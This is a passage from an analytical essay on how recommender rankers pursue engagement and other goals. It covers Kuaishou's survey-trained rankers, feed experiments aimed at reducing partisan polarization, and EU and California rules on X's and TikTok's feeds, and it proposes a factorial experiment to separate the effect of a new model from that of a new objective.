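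The final version, trained with the watch-time reward, raised time in the app by another 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. In a separate test, Kuaishou used it to answer every request from a small group of users. Comments rose by 29% on the main app, but views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7%. The reward did not count showing these videos, so the drop looks like the loss of an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A recommender also has less information about new videos, which could explain part of the drop. Kuaishou calls the decline a critical challenge, presumably because a platform that never shows new videos will struggle to keep its creators.

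### Scoring posts for partisan hostility

All of Kuaishou's rewards start from behaviour in its logs. A language-model scorer can supply a goal that doesn't appear in any log, such as showing people less hostility between political parties.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this goal on X during the American presidential campaign. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is hostility towards supporters of the other party, rather than disagreement about policy.

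The researchers had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. These posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds. An earlier lab test had found that using the same classifier on a fixed feed could reduce polarization, but the new experiment used people's own feeds, which a browser extension reordered as they loaded.

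The ten-day study was completed by 1,256 people. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group, cutting exposure to them by 91%, and added more hostile posts for another. Each treatment group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

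People who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more hostility ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, but opposite results from opposite treatments in two separate experiments are less likely to be a fluke than one result alone. Participants with less hostile feeds also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

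Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. A post that moves far enough down the feed may still go unseen, so the difference between lowering a post and removing it matters less to an author who wants an audience than it does in principle.

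The preprint found no significant effect on sessions, likes, reposts or time spent on X, which is encouraging but not enough to reassure a company. People with less hostile feeds had 1.49 sessions a day, 2.6% fewer than the 1.53 in their control group, and liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96%. With a few hundred people in each group, these differences could easily be chance, but they could also be real. Instagram has launched a change for a much smaller gain in sessions, so a true loss of even 0.26% would matter to it.

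Users can also pick the goals that a language-model scorer ranks for. One example is the *Alexandria* extension, whose library contains 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, according to *The Ranking Effect* (2025). But to learn what a platform could achieve by changing the default feed, researchers need to assign people to a goal at random, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

### Five rankers on three platforms

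*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested in a much larger experiment whether other goals would also reduce polarization, and whether the effect would last. The experiment assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers, and all five used classifiers built on language models.

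Two of the rankers used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for qualities such as compassion and insult. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) had already found that sorting comments by similar qualities made them seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The table gives each ranker's main results in standard deviations (SD). "Experience" refers to a short survey about participants' recent experiences on social media.

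| Ranker | What it did | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change in polarization |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | Polarization −0.042 SD, no significant change in experience |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | No significant change in polarization, experience −0.064 SD |
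| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to interest both sides | No significant change in polarization, less time on X |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | Polarization −0.044 SD, experience −0.068 SD |

Together, the five rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. It shrank partly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

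The effect on polarization is small, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes. If no ranker had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one outcome passed the usual 5% test, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. The result is more believable because all five estimates were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, but dropout rates were similar across groups.

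Participants in the treatment groups spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to help society without hurting its business.

That is a reasonable reading of the X result, but another is possible because the extension changed all three platforms at once for each person. Some of X's increase may have come from people who opened it because they found Facebook less absorbing. If X alone adopted one of these rankers, it might not see the same increase. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so it couldn't measure changes in phone use.

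The small decline in user experience is just as important. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be slightly depressing. The organizers also could not refine the rankers with users first, as a company would. The two rankers with the worst effects on experience both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and some of these may have displaced posts that people valued.

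### Rankers that learn from survey answers

A company can pursue a goal other than engagement without a language model, for example by asking users how they feel about a video and training the ranker on their answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, called EASQ.

The app sometimes shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below a video, and the user can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it less than 2% of the time. This produces fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the behavioural data would outweigh the answers.

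Li and colleagues deal with this by giving the survey its own part of the network, with a small set of extra parameters that behaviour can't overwrite. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{survey}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term trains the main ranker on pairs of videos, using recorded behaviour to decide which should come first. The second trains the separate part to put videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't. The third pushes the main ranker towards the survey's order, with a method that developers normally use to make chatbots follow human preferences. At serving time, the system uses only the main ranker's score. The survey has therefore changed the training objective, but behaviour is still the main task, and the $\lambda$s set how much the survey answers matter.

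Kuaishou tested EASQ for a week on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two settings within its service.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Time in app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

People were more satisfied and used the app more. This is some of the best evidence that a platform can move towards what people say they want without losing engagement. Meta reported a similar pattern when it adapted its Reels ranking to user feedback.

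The two goals may have been similar from the start, though. The app asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the survey collects no answers about videos that people skip at once. Li and colleagues also checked the survey by showing that satisfied users engaged more than average with the same video and dissatisfied users engaged less. This suggests that the answers are reliable, but an answer that agrees with behaviour adds little information. The informative answers come from people who watch to the end and tap "Dissatisfied". A question asked during a video also can't capture regret that comes an hour later. Since the new version had extra parameters as well as new labels, the live test can't show how much of the gain came from each.

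Li and colleagues interpret the increase in time spent as a sign of "sustained user value", and their survey answers point the same way. Some other studies use engagement as the only measure of satisfaction.

A follow-up from Kuaishou shows how this happens. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, start from the fact that behavioural signals often conflict. A user may be more likely to finish video $i$ but more likely to share video $j$. Their system, UAME, gives each video a predicted satisfaction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma^2$, and computes the probability that $i$ should come first as

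$$P(i \text{ above } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Conflicting signals produce a high uncertainty, and training puts more weight on those pairs. UAME adds no survey labels of its own.

Shao and colleagues used survey answers as an offline check. When they added UAME to EASQ, a standard measure of how well the top five videos matched those answers improved by 8.7%. That suggests behaviour contains more information about satisfaction than the ranker had been using. But the "user satisfaction metrics" they list for the live test are retention, time in the app, watch time, views and interactions. Time in the app rose by 0.074% over EASQ and watch time by 0.221%, but these gains would look the same if people had regretted the extra time.

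*MTRec* (2025) goes further and infers satisfaction entirely from behaviour. It assumes that people act to maximize their total "mental reward" and estimates that reward from their actions. If someone clicks on a story and avoids the topic afterwards, the method can infer that the click was a mistake. But someone who watches shouting matches every night and wishes they didn't would appear to enjoy them, because the assumption rules out habits that people regret. The main result of the live test was a 7% increase in average viewing time.

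### When another goal costs engagement

Several of these changes had no detectable cost, which is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose a company has already tuned its ranking to get as much engagement as it can, and then adds another goal with a small weight $\lambda$. Near the top of a smooth hill the ground is almost flat, so engagement $E$ and the other goal $G$ change roughly as

$$E(\lambda)\approx E(0)-a\lambda^2,\qquad G(\lambda)\approx G(0)+b\lambda$$

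If giving a second goal a weight of 1 would reduce engagement by 1%, a weight of 0.1 would reduce it by only 0.01% but still deliver a tenth of the benefit. A company can therefore make small improvements with almost no loss of engagement, even when the two goals conflict. By the same arithmetic, a change ten times as large would lose a hundred times as much engagement, so Kuaishou's modest penalty on content farms is little evidence of how much engagement it would lose by removing them.

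Changing the goal can even raise engagement if the company hadn't already maximized it. EASQ may have worked this way, since it gave the ranker information that the behavioural labels lacked. A company may also have maximized engagement over too short a period. A new goal that lowers engagement in a short test can make up the loss later, as Facebook's quality terms did. None of the live tests at Kuaishou described here lasted long enough to show this.

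Ranking for goals other than engagement does seem to reduce engagement or relevance. Facebook's loss of 0.37 minutes a day would be 1.2% for someone who spends half an hour there, more than twice what OneRec gained on Kuaishou's main app. The prompt that Ghasemian and colleagues used to demote extremist videos also removed most of the relevance that language models had added. A company that launches changes for gains of a tenth of a percent will notice losses of this size.

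Companies will probably adopt ranking goals that benefit their own business. Satisfied users come back, so companies can have a commercial reason to use survey answers in ranking. A less hostile electorate benefits everyone, including people who have never used the platform, but it isn't among the launch metrics these companies have described. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* similarly notes, about an experiment with alternative feeds, that platforms may hesitate to use them if they threaten the business model.

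Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and also the worst effect on people's experience. If a company trained its ranker on satisfaction surveys, the ranker might well learn to remove that news. Milli and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked tweets by what people wanted to see. Giving people the feed they want and improving public debate are separate goals, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

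Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because it would cover phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently. That incentive could also backfire. Creators who learn what the classifier rewards can ask a chatbot to make any post sound curious and compassionate, which would make the scores less informative.

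Some of the researchers are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people choose feeds of this kind on Bluesky and related apps, without waiting for the large platforms to offer them. This avoids the conflict with a platform's launch metric. But the experiment assigned people to a ranker at random, whereas people who choose a less hostile feed may already be the least hostile.

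## What the law requires and what outsiders can check

People on open networks can choose a feed with a different goal. On a large platform, a goal that reduces engagement will probably need a company willing to accept the loss or a law that requires it. Lawmakers can regulate the objective, for example by banning feeds that rank children's videos by watch time, or the design, such as autoplay or the use of personal data. They can also hold a company responsible for the feed's effects or make it disclose how the ranking works.

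Suppose a platform replaces its ranker with a language model but keeps its labels, scoring weights and launch metric. A ban on ranking by watch time and a rule about autoplay would still apply as before. If the platform has told users that it ranks videos by what they are likely to watch, that remains true. Only a rule about effects would require anything new of the platform, because a better predictor can lead to people seeing quite different videos under the same objective.

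### The European case on X's new ranker

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mostly with effects. Article 34 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to mental health. They must do this every year and before they deploy anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, and Article 42 covers what they must report. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

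On January 26, 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender, opened in December 2023, to cover the company's switch to a "Grok-based" ranker. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a notice for technology lawyers, lists Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) as the relevant provisions.

*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) also announces a separate investigation of the Grok chatbot, which people had used to make sexualized images of women and children. The shared name makes the two cases easy to confuse. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), for example, refers to "Grok's recommendation system". Phoenix, the new ranker, has an architecture borrowed from Grok-1 but doesn't read posts, so the chatbot's images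 aren't evidence about the ranking.

The Commission is asking whether X should have submitted a special risk report before it deployed Grok's features. It hasn't settled whether a new ranker would also require one. YouTube's agents could trigger a hundred reports a week if every ranking change required one, but with no such requirement a company could replace its whole ranker and wait up to a year to assess the result. A sensible threshold would depend on how much the change alters what people see, whether or not anyone edited the objective.

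X's case still seems to be undecided. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) treated the Grok investigation as open on December 3, 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the ranker either. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the approval didn't end the Grok investigation. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the service.

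Two other DSA articles would be less affected by a new model. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender in plain language, including why some count for more than others. X's decision to cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5 seems more relevant to this duty than its change of architecture. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the familiar way to comply. A feed ranked by a language model could also comply, since the model can rate posts for civility or usefulness without any information about the reader.

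### TikTok and the use of viewing time

The Commission went much further against TikTok. On November 6, 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The regulators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and were concerned about what happens when someone sees hundreds of them.

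The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos by what users explicitly say they want, instead of by signals such as how long they watch. Regulators rarely take a position on this, and the Commission's is close to the hopeful view of language models. But the legal claim is still about effects, so TikTok could in principle satisfy Articles 34 and 35 by breaking up the runs of similar videos while still ranking by predicted viewing. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and can still challenge them.

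A new model would matter here even if TikTok kept its old objective. A better predictor might detect a teenager's interest in diet videos after three views instead of ten, and so start a run of them sooner. It might also detect that the same teenager likes climbing and football. TikTok would have to find out which happens.

The Commission also says that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. This could happen if TikTok treats the tap as one more input to a prediction, but also if it set the taps to expire, so the finding alone doesn't reveal the system's objective.

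### Feeds for minors

The EU's proposed KIDS Act comes closest to regulating what a ranker learns from. The European Commission introduced it in September 2026, and it needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the act would make some of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors binding. The guidelines tell platforms not to use implicit engagement signals for minors unless this is in the child's best interests. KGI, the Georgetown University institute that published *Better Feeds*, notes that the guidelines recommend survey answers and chosen topics instead.

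Published accounts differ on how far the KIDS Act's clause restricts engagement signals. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, reports that recommenders would have to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. Martin describes a ban on relying *solely* on engagement signals. If the law bans only sole reliance, a feed might comply by adding a term for the user's chosen interests to its engagement score with any positive weight, even one too small to change the order of any two posts. If platforms must drop the signals, they would lose the labels used to train most of their forecasts, and a ranker like Phoenix couldn't work for minors in its present form.

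Lawmakers will also have to decide what counts as an implicit signal. A language model can turn someone's viewing history into a readable profile, such as "enjoys extreme diets". Because the user never said this, the profile should probably count as an engagement signal unless the user confirms it.

KGI argues that rules about signals aren't enough, and that the guidelines should require platforms to optimize for long-term user value, meaning what people want when they think ahead. This would regulate the objective directly, but it would be much harder to enforce, since a company can train on survey answers and still decide which changes to launch by counting return visits.

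California instead regulates personalization. Its 2024 law, SB 976, stops platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent, and sets a default limit of one hour a day. The law covers feeds that use information associated with the user, including information the user provides, with some exceptions, such as one for searches. A feed built on a teenager's stored written wishes would therefore probably need consent, even though the Commission wants feeds of this kind. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

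Meta, Google and TikTok are challenging California's SB 976 as a restriction on speech. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block its main provisions. Davila called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his view, ranking cat videos by whether someone will watch them doesn't express a value judgment the way a ban on self-harm content does.

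Under this reasoning, a better engagement predictor still only reflects users' behavior back to them. A company that uses a language model to promote compassion has made a value judgment, so it might have a stronger claim to constitutional protection. This is an inference from the ruling, and a higher court may reject the distinction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts.

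| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Status in late 2026 | Does a new model under the old objective trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Effects | In force, with cases open against X and TikTok | Yes, if the risks change |
| DSA Article 27 | Disclosure | In force | Only if the main parameters change |
| DSA Article 38 | Design | In force | No, the other feed must exist either way |
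| EU guidelines on minors | Signals used in ranking | Published in 2025 | No, they apply equally before and after |
| KIDS Act | Signals and design | Proposed | No, it would apply equally before and after |
| Digital Fairness Act | Design, such as autoplay | Still forthcoming in November | Probably not |
| California's SB 976 | Personalization | In force during an appeal, with age checks due in January 2027 | No, it applies equally before and after |

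The California dates come from Rijo (2026), *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, and the account of the Digital Fairness Act comes from Isola (2026), *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. A rule with a "no" in the last column isn't necessarily weak. SB 976 applies however well a model predicts, so a company can't escape it by changing models.

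### What each kind of access reveals

A rule about objectives is only useful if someone can check the objective. Companies and regulators have given outsiders access to different parts of these systems, but each kind of access leaves something important hidden.

| Access | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | The form of the score, the predicted actions, the filters | What the trained model has learned, and whether this code is what runs |
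| Weight values | How much each forecast counts | Whether the forecasts are accurate, and why the company chose the weights |
| Training labels | What counts as success for each forecast | How much that success counts in the ranking |
| Launch metrics | What the company selects for | Which posts people see as a result |
| A/B results | The effect of a change on the outcomes measured | Outcomes nobody measured, and tests nobody released |
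| Outside audits | What the feed shows to real people or test accounts | Which part of the system is responsible |

X is the best example of how far code can take an outsider. Its August 2026 release included the weights, but not Phoenix's trained parameters or the measures that decide launches. Without the parameters, even the weights are ambiguous. Suppose the model's forecast for action $j$ is off by a constant factor $k_j$, so that it gives $k_j p_j$ where the true probability is $p_j$. The score is then

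$$\sum_j w_j\,(k_j\,p_j)=\sum_j (w_j k_j)\,p_j$$

and the effective weight on action $j$ is $w_jk_j$. X's published weights make a reply worth ten likes. If the model overstated every reply probability by half and got likes right, a reply would really be worth 15. A new model that fixed the error would bring it back to ten, so replies would lose a third of their influence although nobody had touched the weights. A company could clear this up without releasing its model by publishing a table of predicted and actual rates for each action.

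Reading the code also doesn't reveal why a term is there. Someone who read YouTube's reward file would see the multiplier that favours active viewing, but not that YouTube kept it because it raised the launch metrics. A team trying to make viewers happier could have written the same formula. Outsiders can't confirm that published code matches the live system either. An auditor inside the company could check by replaying a day's requests through the published version and comparing the results with what users saw.

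Official risk reports give outsiders limited information. Isola examined TikTok's 2025 report, which rates a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them. The main safeguard against rabbit holes is a set of models that spread out similar videos when each is within the rules. But the evidence for the lower rating includes removals of videos that *break* the rules, and Isola points out that removals can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also gives little information about how often similar recommendations follow an initial viewing, which readers would need to know.

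The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission demand that a company explain how it designs and tests its recommender, and it lets approved researchers request internal data. But companies don't always provide access. X was fined €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little data. In the TikTok case, officials had internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

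That is reasonable for a case about effects. If a feed shows vulnerable people long runs of harmful videos, it doesn't matter much whether the label, the weights or the model is the cause. But TikTok would need to know the cause to fix the problem, and a regulator who ordered a change of objective would need to know whether TikTok had made the change.

### An experiment that would separate the model from the objective

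In the most informative test, a platform would randomly assign users to the four combinations of old or new model and old or new objective. The old objective would use the existing labels and weights. The new one could add a forecast of survey answers, with enough weight to affect the recommendations. Both models would need to train on the same logs and survey answers, since otherwise the new objective would also come with better data.

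Some invented satisfaction scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, show why all four groups are necessary.

| | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 52 |
| New model | 51 | 56 |

A platform that switched both at once would see a gain of 6 points and could credit either. In fact the model alone adds 1 point and the objective alone adds 2. The other 3 come from combining them, which is the interaction

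$$(S_{11}-S_{01})-(S_{10}-S_{00})=(56-52)-(51-50)=3$$

where the first index is 1 for the new model and the second is 1 for the new objective. People who hope that language models make a better goal possible should expect a positive interaction. If the model gained as much under the old objective as under the new one, they would have to give up the claim that it had made the new goal easier to pursue, although the goal might still be worth adopting.

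The platform could test whether pretraining makes a language model favor certain content by repeating *PLUM*'s comparison on live traffic. It would add a test group that gets recommendations from the same network trained from random starting values. If the two versions were equally accurate but one showed more news or more famous publishers, pretraining would be the likely reason.

The candidate pool has to stay the same, or the test can't separate the effect of a better ranker from that of better retrieval. This is difficult because retrieval depends on people's histories, which diverge once they see different feeds. The platform can freeze the retrieval system and have every ranker score the same candidates at each request, while showing the user only one of the resulting lists. Comparing the lists then gives the difference in exposure. Each group's model also shouldn't train on new data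 from the other groups, since the old model would otherwise learn from posts that the new one had found. Nobody should retune the weights during the test, because an automated search for weights that increase return visits could undo the new objective unnoticed.

The platform would measure three outcomes over at least several months:

- *Exposure* means which topics, sources, creators and writing styles people see, including runs of similar posts.
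- *Stated satisfaction* should come from surveys of randomly chosen views, including videos that people skipped, and from questions asked a day later.
- *Retention* is whether people are still using the service months later. It tells the company what the change costs, and says little about whether users are better off.

These outcomes need very different numbers of people. For a comparison of two groups with a standard 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

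$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\delta$ is the size of the effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A satisfaction effect of 0.04 standard deviations requires about 9,800 answers per group. If 80% of users normally stay, a change of 0.2 percentage points in retention requires about 627,000 people per group. An interaction of the same size requires twice as many, or about five million across the four groups. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with 9,386 people, could never have detected it, so only a large platform can run the full version.

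Even this experiment wouldn't vary the launch metric. To vary it, a company would have to run its whole development process twice from the same starting point, choosing changes by return visits in one branch and by later satisfaction in the other. This used to be extremely expensive. It may not be with optimization agents as cheap as YouTube's, although the live traffic would cost much more than the agents. Comparing the two feeds after six months would show the effect of selecting changes for engagement, which a test of a single change can't show.

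### The case against requiring it

Companies have some good reasons to resist a mandate. They would have to keep an old ranker running for months and give some users what they believe is a worse feed. Creators would also respond to the mixture of feeds on the platform, so the results could miss much of what would happen if everyone switched. Assigning whole countries instead of individual users would help, but there are few countries to compare. A company that changes its ranker every week could also fairly object that the results would be out of date when they arrived.

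Experiments also raise an ethical problem. Martin reports that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. According to an internal review, the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. An ordinary control group can therefore leave minors without safety protections, although this case doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. A required experiment should exclude minors, give every group the same safety protections, and have someone outside the product team enforce rules for stopping early.

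Trade secrets are a better argument against publishing a ranker than against testing one. To test it, a regulator needs the group averages, the survey wording and proof that the models and weights were the agreed ones, and can receive most of this in confidence. The risk of manipulation is also a better argument against publishing than against testing. Marketers soon wrote guides to X's published weights, and a spammer can use the information that copying a link has a weight of 20. It's hard to see how either could use a test result showing that a new model raised satisfaction by one point. The Commission similarly keeps its own testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

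The hardest question is who would choose the new objective. A government could choose one that favours posts that suit it, and in the United States its order would probably face a free-speech challenge. If the choice were left to the company, it could pick an objective so close to engagement that the test would be certain to show no difference. A workable compromise might let the company choose from surveys it already runs, while an independent auditor sets a minimum weight for the chosen survey before the test starts.

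Article 35 lists testing and adapting a recommender as ways to reduce risk, so the Commission could plausibly seek such an experiment as part of a settlement, without a new law. The experiment would make most sense when a very large platform replaces its whole ranker, as X did. For smaller changes, the platform could release the calibration table and the launch metrics, which would take far less effort and let outsiders answer many of the same questions.
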